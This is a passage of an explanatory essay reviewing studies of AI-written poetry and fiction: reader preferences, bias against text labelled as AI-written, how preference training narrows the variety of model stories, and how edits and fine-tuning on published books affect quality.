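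In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five by ChatGPT, and guessed which were ChatGPT's. They were right 46.6% of the time. That is slightly below chance, but over 16,340 guesses the difference is too large to be luck, so the readers shared some mistaken idea of what a machine's poem looks like.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by ChatGPT and five by poets, on 14 qualities. On a seven-point scale, ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality. Each of its poems scored higher than every human one, which would happen about once in 252 times if authorship made no difference. The largest gap was for rhythm. Originality was the only quality on which ChatGPT had no clear lead.

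Porter and Machery think the readers preferred poems they could understand. The ChatGPT poem in the style of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, whereas T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" satirises a newspaper that no longer exists and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. Readers expected to like human poems more, so they took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it. Once Porter and Machery accounted for the quality ratings, readers were no longer more likely to credit ChatGPT's poems to a person.

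In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry Is Incompetent and Banal*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to both the poems and the choice of readers. About 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds didn't know their assigned poet at all. Porter and Machery describe them as non-experts, so their result is sound for such readers, but it gives no reason to think that people who read poetry regularly would agree.

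The details of the study also favoured ChatGPT. Porter and Machery left out each poet's ten most popular poems. In the full set of 100 poems, 89% of ChatGPT's rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones, so a reader who likes rhyme would have preferred ChatGPT's. Judging by the pay rates, people spent about ten minutes on the second experiment, in which they read ten poems and answered some 150 questions about them. That leaves about a minute per poem. Readers working at that speed would probably miss Eliot's satire, but raters who produce training data also work quickly.

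### Stories by ChatGPT and by people

*Bot or not*, an August 2026 study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in *Judgment and Decision Making*, extends this to fiction. It used six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Each adult participant read one story (Digital Trends, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*) and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. The published version has 1,682 participants in this experiment, and an earlier preprint has 1,498.

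ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). These differences are modest, and with only three stories on each side, one weak human story could account for much of them, even with a large number of readers.

Another 905 people read one story of each kind and tried to tell which was which. About 40% succeeded in one test and 52% in the other. Guessing would give 50%, so the readers in the first test did worse than chance, perhaps for the reason Porter and Machery give. Readers did better if they said they knew a lot about AI, but not if they said they knew a lot about literature.

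Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People like AI stories better") reports the researchers' suggestion that AI stories are clearer and less complex than most human fiction. This fits a larger analysis of more than 50,000 AI stories by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. They found that AI stories over-explain their themes and keep to tidy, single plots, while human stories are more morally ambiguous and handle time in more complicated ways. The headline of 404 Media's article on that analysis, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, treats these traits of AI stories as faults, though they may have pleased the readers in the Villanova study.

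### The name on the poem

A rating also depends on who the reader thinks wrote the piece. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some people that all ten poems were by poets and told others that they were all by AI. The second group rated the same poems 0.8 points lower for overall quality. That difference is almost as large as ChatGPT's real advantage of one point. In Sears and Weisberg's study, believing that a person had written the story added about 3% to its rating, roughly half as much as ChatGPT actually having written it did.

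It is well established that people rate creative writing lower when it is labelled as AI-generated. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, that found this for poems and stories. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted when researchers tried to reduce it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which readers found more meaning in lines credited to a famous poet than in the same lines credited to a computer program, so the bias isn't only politeness towards human authors.

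This problem probably doesn't affect most preference pairs. Raters usually know that a model wrote both pieces, and if knowing this lowers their opinion of each by the same amount, their choice stays the same. But beliefs about authorship can affect the choice when a rater compares a human piece with a machine piece and thinks they can tell which is which. They can also affect votes and likes on websites that show the author's name.

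Authorship labels matter more when researchers test a finished model. If readers know which poem a machine wrote, their ratings reflect their attitude to machines as well as their taste, so a fair comparison has to hide who wrote each poem.

### Two kinds of reader

The lay readers in these studies tended to like AI writing, while literary experts have mostly rejected it. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain such conflicts by modelling each reader's taste separately. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers who hadn't been told who wrote each one. The share of comparisons in which readers favoured the AI text varied widely across the four datasets for which the paper plots it.

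| Readers | AI texts | Human texts | AI text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | A small fine-tuned model | Average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Twelve language models | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict from these features which of two texts the reader would prefer, then checked which features it relied on most. The readers fell into two clusters. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. In the business students' dataset, the AI texts had longer sentences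 and a wider vocabulary than the human ones but were easier to read. The other cluster was mostly experts, whose choices depended more on variety of theme, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of mood. The human texts they favoured were also less cheerful. The literature students were split between the two clusters.

The analysis didn't use the readers' backgrounds to form the clusters, which makes the match with expertise more convincing. But as the table shows, the groups also read different texts. The business students compared a small model with average writers, and the experts compared chatbots with Pron or *The New Yorker*. Even the business students might have favoured *The New Yorker* over GPT-3.5. The clusters could also reflect differences in the texts, because a feature can help predict someone's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read. To separate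 taste from material, lay and expert readers would have to judge the same stories, as Kaufman's raters did with poems.

Still, there is good evidence that lay and expert taste differ, at least for poetry. Kaufman's and Lamb's studies both found a difference when the two groups judged the same texts. Writers with graduate degrees in creative writing have also judged ordinary chatbot prose harshly. Whichever taste is better, a model trained on lay ratings will learn the lay preference.

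### Opposite tastes, averaged

Raters disagree within each group as well as between experts and lay readers. Each rating can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which every rater in the group would give, and a personal part. If raters' scores all vary about equally, the correlation between two raters equals the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared part. By that measure, taste common to the group accounted for about a third of the variation in a single expert's scores in Kaufman's study and about an eighth in a single lay rater's. The rest was individual taste, carelessness and mood, which can be told apart only by checking whether a person's choices are consistent.

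A reward model fitted to everyone's choices treats differences in personal taste as noise. This works well when people differ in many unrelated ways, but not when they form groups with opposite tastes. Suppose half the raters like goldfish poems that rhyme and have a clear message, and the other half like difficult, fragmentary ones. A third kind of poem is a compromise, with loose rhymes and one puzzling image. At first, the language model writes each kind a third of the time.

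| Poem | Reward for rhyme-lovers | Reward for difficulty-lovers | Pooled reward | Probability after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Difficult | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 27% of the rhyme-lovers and 95% of the difficulty-lovers choose the compromise over the rhymed poem. Overall, the compromise wins 61% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.45. It beats the difficult poem by the same margin, and the rhymed and difficult poems tie. Training then makes the compromise the model's usual poem, although nearly three-quarters of each group prefer their own favourite.

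This is a decent result if everyone has to share one model, since the average reward for each group rises from 2.33 to 2.75. But training a separate model for each group with the same penalty would give an average of 3.98.

The result also depends on both groups finding the compromise nearly as good as their favourite. If its reward were 1 for each group instead of 3, training would cut its probability to 8%, and the model would write each favourite 46% of the time. The result depends on group size too. If 60% of the raters loved rhyme and 40% loved difficulty, and the model could write only the rhymed poem or the difficult one, the trained model would write the rhymed poem about 83% of the time.

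Il Foglio reports that Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who wasn't involved in the Villanova study, thinks language models learn to behave like an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone. The example shows how that could happen even if no rater wanted it.

### Learning one person's taste

An alternative is to train on one person's ratings. In *NANO*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-2 and two people of different ages and backgrounds. Each person rated completions of three openings: "Surprisingly,", "This hotel is very awesome because" and "This restaurant is disgusting because". They each gave 64 ratings per opening over four rounds, and the model trained on the ratings after every round. Each person then rated 50 sentences from their own final model and 50 from the other person's, shuffled together.

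Each person preferred their own model's sentences for all three openings. One person's hotel model wrote about clean bathrooms and comfortable rooms, and the other's wrote about convenient locations.

The same numbers give a rough measure of how much taste the two people shared. On a five-point scale, they gave the untrained model an average of 2.66, the model trained by the other person 3.65 and their own model 4.15. About two-thirds of the gain came from things both of them liked, which probably include sentences that make sense and answer the prompt. The proportion was about 80% for the hotel and restaurant sentences but only 30% for "Surprisingly,", where the two had to agree on what counts as surprising. Two people are too few to generalise from, but the proportion for literary writing is probably closer to the one for "Surprisingly," than to the one for hotels and restaurants.

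Fan and colleagues also compared ratings with asking people to describe their preferences in the prompt. When people had five minutes for either, ratings captured their taste better than descriptions by 7.3 percentage points, and using both was better by 14.5. Current models follow written descriptions far better than GPT-2 did, so the advantage of ratings may now be smaller.

Gaurav Sahu and Olga Vechtomova studied taste in poetry, though only in single lines, in *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration* (2025). Ten people who write or perform, including the two researchers, marked 200 machine-written lines as inspiring or not. The paper reports an average agreement of 65.3%, but this includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Different people agreed 61.5% of the time on average, compared with about 50% if they had marked the lines at random.

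They then trained a small model for each person on features such as imagery, emotional tone and how predictable the words are. The models predicted people's answers to new lines with an average accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 61.1% for always giving each person's more common answer. Each test used only about 50 lines, so the individual results are uncertain, but the average suggests that much of the disagreement that looks like noise reflects each person's consistent taste. The results also mean that about 150 of a person's own answers predicted their taste better than another participant's answers did.

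The features that mattered differed from person to person. One of the researchers responded strongly to imagery, while another participant liked lines that avoided cliché. The best small model correctly predicted 92% of one researcher's choices and 87% of the other's. Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose language model, reached about 75% and 70%, even with hundreds of examples in its prompt.

Sahu and Vechtomova built a filter to find lines a person will like, but didn't use it to train a model to write them. Gwern Branwen's project did train a model on one person's overall taste, but more than 7,000 comparisons of tunes produced no measurable improvement. For the hotel sentences, 64 ratings may have been enough because GPT-2 already wrote plenty of sentences about bathrooms and locations. Lines that suit a particular reader can be much rarer. When Sahu and Vechtomova tried ChatGPT and Claude as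 sources, their participants found fewer than 1% of the lines evocative, so even a perfect filter would have to screen more than a hundred lines, on average, to find an evocative one.

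## Does training on ratings make the writing more alike?

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 the story without its ending and had it write 100 endings, which were sensible but unlike Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 he says to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery.

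Someone who rates two of these endings will probably not notice the pattern, because the second left appears in both endings in only a quarter of pairs. Even a rater who has already seen it a dozen times has to choose one ending, and the label can't record that both are stale. The reward model also scores pieces one at a time, so only the KL penalty protects variety. Writing one excellent poem a hundred times earns the same average reward as writing a hundred different poems of equal quality.

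### How training concentrates probability

With the four goldfish poems, the chance that two requests produce the same kind of poem is 46% before training. Mild training (β = 1) lowers it to 29%, because the reward model gives higher scores to kinds of poem that the model seldom wrote. Stronger training (β = 0.25) raises it to 74%. In the run on Reddit votes, "galactic" got into almost every story in roughly the same way.

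Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose another cause, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional text even when it is no better. The reward would then include a bonus for familiarity:

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The starting model's probability serves as a measure of familiarity, since the model learned it from a huge amount of ordinary text, and α sets the size of the bonus. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β). The bonus contributes exp(α × log(starting probability) / β), which is the starting probability raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the starting probability itself gives

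new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If all the poems are equally good, the last factor is the same for each, and training simply raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one.

If raters considered all four goldfish poems equally good and α were only 0.1, they would choose the couplets over the joke 52% of the time and over the cat 60% of the time. Few people would notice this bias in the data.

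| Poem | Starting probability | Familiarity bonus | New probability, β = 0.1 (power 2) | New probability, β = 0.05 (power 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Joke | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Haiku | 0.09 | −0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Cat | 0.01 | −0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The chance of getting the same kind of poem twice rises from 46% to 66% and then 80%, although no rater thinks the couplets are better. This bonus always favours the kind of poem the model already writes most, whereas differences in quality can favour a rare one.

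To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of human-rated answers to general requests. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more familiar answer, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model, as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When the answers differed in familiarity by one standard deviation, the more familiar one was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though one of the four was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

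These estimates don't transfer easily to poems. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear sentences are also more predictable, so part of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for good prose. The derivation also uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the estimate uses the average per token. For a poem of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06 rather than 6.7, a mild effect. Zhang and colleagues give typicality bias a "central role" in the loss of variety, but on these numbers it looks more like one of several causes.

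### Which stage of training narrows the writing?

Robert Kirk and colleagues had shown by 2024 that RLHF makes a model's output less varied than fine-tuning on examples does (cited in Li, Zhu and colleagues, *Narrative Flattening*, 2026). Later experiments followed a single model through its stages of training.

Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. They scored variety by how much the continuations differed in meaning, with a higher percentage meaning more variety. The base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on examples reduced this to 20.8%, and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it further to 10.8%. Fine-tuning on examples therefore lowered the score by more points than DPO did.

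Li and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on more than 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*. They cut each story off partway and had each version of the model continue it five times. Variation in style among the five continuations fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning on examples, then to about 40% after DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. In both experiments, preference training roughly halved the variety left after fine-tuning. The results differ on which stage reduced variety more, perhaps because one experiment measured meaning and the other style.

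With training, the OLMo model also adapted less to the story it was continuing. Li and colleagues compared *The New Yorker* with two collections of less literary fiction. The largest difference in style between the collections was 0.61 on their scale when people wrote the endings and 0.01 when the fully trained model did. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of sentences in the human endings to *New Yorker* stories, 47% in the base model's endings and 7.5% in the fully trained model's. No readers judged whether the fully trained model's endings were worse.

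Some of the variety that training removed wasn't worth keeping. Across the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did, which suggests instability more than range. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) left a base model out of its comparison because the model didn't write coherent stories. The paper also cites two studies in which further training of a base model increased novelty or variety of meaning. But the trained OLMo model's style varied only about half as much as the human authors' did.

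West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in a task without prose. They asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with 7 slightly more common. All four trained versions chose 7 far more often, as they would if training had raised the base model's probabilities to a power. The version trained only on examples was the least skewed. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original in every case, while training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original.

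### Elias the lighthouse keeper

The newest models still produce similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 5,000 stories each, using prompts as plain as "Write a story." A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contain at least one of just 11 words. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

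Typicality bias doesn't explain well why the name Elias is so common in the generated stories. It occurs 2,428 times per million words there, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the web fiction used to train the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. If raters liked all names equally, typicality bias would raise each name's probability to a power, which doesn't change their order, so the most common name would stay the most common. This argument isn't conclusive, because the name a model is most likely to use in a story can differ from the most frequent name on the web.

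In Olmo 3's later training data, one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The increase may not reflect human taste, because Olmo 3's developers took the preferred answers from a larger language model, and the words may come from that model. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards a small stock of safe ones.

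Language models repeat phrases as well as names. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in Gemma's pieces. The ratio is this large partly because people hardly ever use the name. Variants of "heart hammered against ribs" were about 1,200 times as frequent. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people did.

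Models' stories have similar plots as well as similar names. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Annotators read a story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model, and the other two were by a human and a different model, annotators chose the model's story 91% of the time. In an automated version of the test with far more comparisons, a second story by the same model was the closer match 80% to 90% of the time for most models, but for human stories, a second human story was the closer match only 31% of the time.

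A human story was therefore usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel think that leading models converge on an average narrative, which would produce this result. If human stories are points scattered independently around a centre, the average squared distance between two stories is twice the average squared distance from a story to the centre. A model that always wrote the central story would therefore be closer to human stories, on average, than they are to one another.

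Different companies' models also share plots. Xu and colleagues measured how often each plot element in a story recurred when a model continued the same story 20 times from various points. Plot elements from human-written stories seldom recurred. GPT-4 predicted Llama 3's plots almost as well as Llama 3 did, so the low recurrence for human stories probably isn't just because GPT-4 can't predict another author. Unlike the stage-by-stage experiments, these comparisons with human writers can't separate the effect of ratings from that of the rest of training.

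### What it costs to restore variety

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five poems instead of one, and asks the model to give the probability of each. A narrowed model gives its most typical response to any request, but the typical response to this one is a set of different poems. When asked five times for a joke about cars, a model repeated the same pun about a fork in the road, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes.

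People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain comes from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities as well adds little, though it seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse, but its tests included simple questions with many correct answers, which are unlike poems.

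The method lowered the average quality score for stories by nine models from 59.7 to 56.5 out of 100, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while measured variety rose from 22.3% to 34.7%. GPT-4.1's score fell by 5.2 points, but that of OpenAI's o3 rose by 0.8. Asking for the stories in several rounds of one conversation reduced the average loss to 0.7 points and raised variety to 36.0%. The human raters in this study judged only variety, so the quality figures depend on Claude's scores alone.

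Other methods change the training. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by John Joon Young Chung and colleagues to add terms to the DPO objective that reward a piece for deviating from others. One simple way is to give extra weight to pairs in which the more unusual piece won. If raters are evenly split between the couplets and the cat poem, ordinary DPO favours neither. Counting each win for the cat twice has the same effect as a 67% preference for it. But if only 40% of raters choose the cat, the same weighting raises its share to 57%, and the model learns to favour a poem that most raters rejected. The weight must therefore be small enough to break ties without reversing clear preferences.

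*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) avoids this trade-off by teaching a trained model to switch to looser writing, like a base model's, in marked passages. Annotators judged its stories more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model on more varied fiction before reinforcement learning begins.

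Some ways of removing overused phrases lower writing quality much more than others. When Paech and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma to avoid these phrases, it removed about 80% of them but lowered writing quality, as judged by GPT-5, by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Their own training method, which adjusts only the token where an unwanted phrase would begin, removed 83% to 92% and lowered quality by about 1%. Neither method is designed to change a plot. In one of their examples, the model learns to name a princess "Nadia" or "Freya" instead of "Elara", but her story may stay the same. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, telling a model what to avoid or making its choice of words more random also did little to increase narrative variety.

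### If a reader wants only one good poem

Someone who asks for one poem may lose nothing if the next hundred people get almost the same one, and gains if training made that poem better. But the advantage can disappear if the reader asks for a few alternatives.

Suppose one model's poems average 6 out of 10 for a particular reader, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a more varied model's poems average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first model is better for a single poem. With four drafts to choose from, the reader's favourite scores about 6.5 from either model. With ten, it scores 6.8 from the first model and 7.3 from the second. *PRISM* (2026) makes the same point about sampling in general, that a narrowed model keeps returning to the same outputs, so its rare, stronger ones are harder to find. Later training suffers too, because reinforcement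 learning relies on differences between drafts, and a narrowed model's drafts are nearly alike.

Repetition can also spoil a single poem. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's story may seem novel to someone who has read few others by it and banal to someone who knows its work. A reader may find the first character named Elias charming, but probably not the twentieth. The judges in West and Potts's contest noticed the loss of originality in the poems themselves, without reading hundreds of them.

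The sameness is easiest to see for people who read many writers' work. An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which both Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues cite, found that help from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike as a group. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety, cites a study in which essays written with trained models varied less in meaning than essays written with base models. Each writer may be pleased with the result, but if 200 people asked these models for a story and sent whatever they got to a magazine, the editor could expect about 100 of the stories to include a lighthouse.

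## Do edits and good books teach what ratings do not?

The lighthouses and stock phrases could reflect a limit on what language models can write, or they could result from training. One way to find out is to have a model learn from something more detailed than ratings, such as edits or good books. If its writing improves a lot, the model was capable of better writing than it produced after learning from ratings.

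One recent experiment suggests that training narrows models' writing much more than their taste as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models from the base model through fine-tuning on examples to DPO. The models' stories became more predictable at each stage, on all ten prompts. But when the same models judged pairs of stories, training hardly increased their preference for predictable writing.

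### What an edit adds to a choice

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue that choosing between two flawed texts does little to improve a model, and that the choice is hard to interpret because the texts may differ in many ways. They instead asked professional writers to correct the model's text. Each original and its corrected version form a preference pair, with the corrected version labelled as preferred.

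When a writer edits a model's draft, the two versions differ only where the writer changed something. In one paragraph about a restaurant, a model described the hum of conversation and the clinking of chopsticks. The edited version explains that a father and daughter have eaten dinner there for two years, since the mother died. If developers trained on such a pair with DPO, the terms in the loss for the shared words before the first change would cancel exactly. Many of the later words are also the same, so training would act mainly on the edits. If the pair were two unrelated poems, training would credit every word of the preferred poem and blame every word of the other.

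The resulting collection, called LAMP, contains 1,057 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing made 8,035 edits to them. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and cliché for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. The models used clichés and ornamental language even though they had been instructed in the prompt to avoid both. The writers found similar faults in all three models and scored their paragraphs about equally.

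Edits also record personal taste. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they changed overlapped only moderately (0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agreement fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault.

To check whether the edits were improvements, twelve of the writers ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs that they hadn't worked on. The version edited by a writer came first 65% of the time, and the unedited one came last 60% of the time. These figures and the average ranks imply that the writer's version beat the unedited one in roughly four out of five rankings. So the label "edited is better" is usually right, at least according to judges who had learned the same list of faults.

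The third version in each ranking was the model's own revision, guided by examples of the writers' edits. It usually ranked between the other two. Marking the faulty passages for the model in advance didn't change its average rank, so the model's main difficulty was writing better replacements rather than finding the faults. This is some evidence of a limit in the model, or at least of a limit that examples in a prompt don't overcome.

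### A reward model trained on corrections

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same team (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained what they call Writing Quality Reward Models on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs in an enlarged LAMP, and on the writers' scores for each paragraph before and after editing. The best model averaged 74.3% accuracy across five sets of comparisons. The table compares it with GPT-4o, judging without examples, and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

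| Comparison | Reward model | GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs, edited and unedited | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Published authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Creative writing by AI, judged by crowd votes | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

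The average gives each set equal weight. If every comparison counts equally, accuracy is 70.0%, because the crowd votes are the largest set. The near-perfect score for published authors against AI is weak evidence of taste, since a detector that only recognises machine text does just as well. The edited paragraphs and the student imitations are better tests, because the detector is close to guessing on both. GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the published author 92.5% of the time, and many existing reward models also favour AI writing.

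The reward model predicted crowd votes no better than chance. This isn't surprising, since lay and expert readers often disagree. But no model in the comparison reached 60% accuracy on these votes, and many of the votes may be close to random.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested whether the reward model could choose among drafts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite faults as the writers had done. For each of 100 first drafts, one of these models produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked three unlabelled versions: that pick, a randomly chosen edit and the first draft. The reward model's pick had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Most of the gain therefore came from selection. Even the random edits were partly selected, because the team had discarded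 any version that the reward model scored below the first draft.

The reward model agreed with the experts' preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for two versions differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual expert agreed with it only 55% of the time. Long training would depend on many such close decisions. The team used the reward model only to select drafts, so their result doesn't show whether a writing model trained against it would avoid overoptimisation.

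Corrections to AI paragraphs contain many examples of faults but few of excellent writing. So to compare models with published authors, the team had to add human paragraphs to the training data, with a score of 10 for award-winning authors and 7.5 for published students. The retrained reward model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6. Part of that gap comes from the assigned scores. But the newest models' scores rose to about 7.0 when the prompt described the content in detail. AI fiction may therefore be weak partly because of its content, which sentence-by-sentence editing can only partly fix.

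### Twenty-eight writers and fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used books instead of corrections. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Haruki Murakami. For each author, a writer received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of one passage, then wrote a version of that passage in 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

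The researchers also bought the books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise every excerpt, and trained the author's copy to write each excerpt from its summary. They left out the passage used in the test.

The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. A majority vote among three writers or five lay readers decided each pair.

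| Share of pairs in which the AI excerpt won | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the AI writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The change was even larger for GPT-4o alone, which won 12% of the expert comparisons when prompted and about 60% after training on the books.

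The lay readers' 56% for prompted models could be chance, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe it in one place as no clear preference. A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), settles the question with more readers. Its 516 college-educated general readers clearly favoured the prompted models' writing quality. In individual choices, rather than majority verdicts, general readers chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% after. The experts' share rose from roughly a quarter to 58%, a real but modest preference.

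The judges' explanations show what changed for the experts. In Gemini's imitation of Roxane Gay, the narrator calls herself a paradox, a kaleidoscope and a jumble of contradictions. One expert lost count of how often she repeated the idea without giving an example. In the fine-tuned model's imitation of George Saunders, an assassin sits in a parked car, eating biscuits and listening to traffic reports while he justifies his next killing to God. An expert preferred this version to the human one for what those details reveal about the man. Lay readers more often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow.

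### What the fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning removed many of the usual signs of AI writing. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores. Clichés explained about 16% of that relationship, and clichés and two other measured features of style together explained about 25%. After fine-tuning, these features explained almost none of it. The experts were therefore reacting to more than clichés, though the analysis doesn't identify most of what bothered them.

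Across the 30 authors, the amount of text used for fine-tuning had almost no relationship with readers' preferences, even though Tony Tulathimutte's model was trained on two books and Murakami's on 22. If GPT-4o had been learning the craft of fiction from these books, more pages should probably have helped. The result fits better with the view that fine-tuning made the model more likely to write in a way it already could. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers trained on the books three times for most authors but only once for four whose books were long or numerous, which partly evened out the amount of training.

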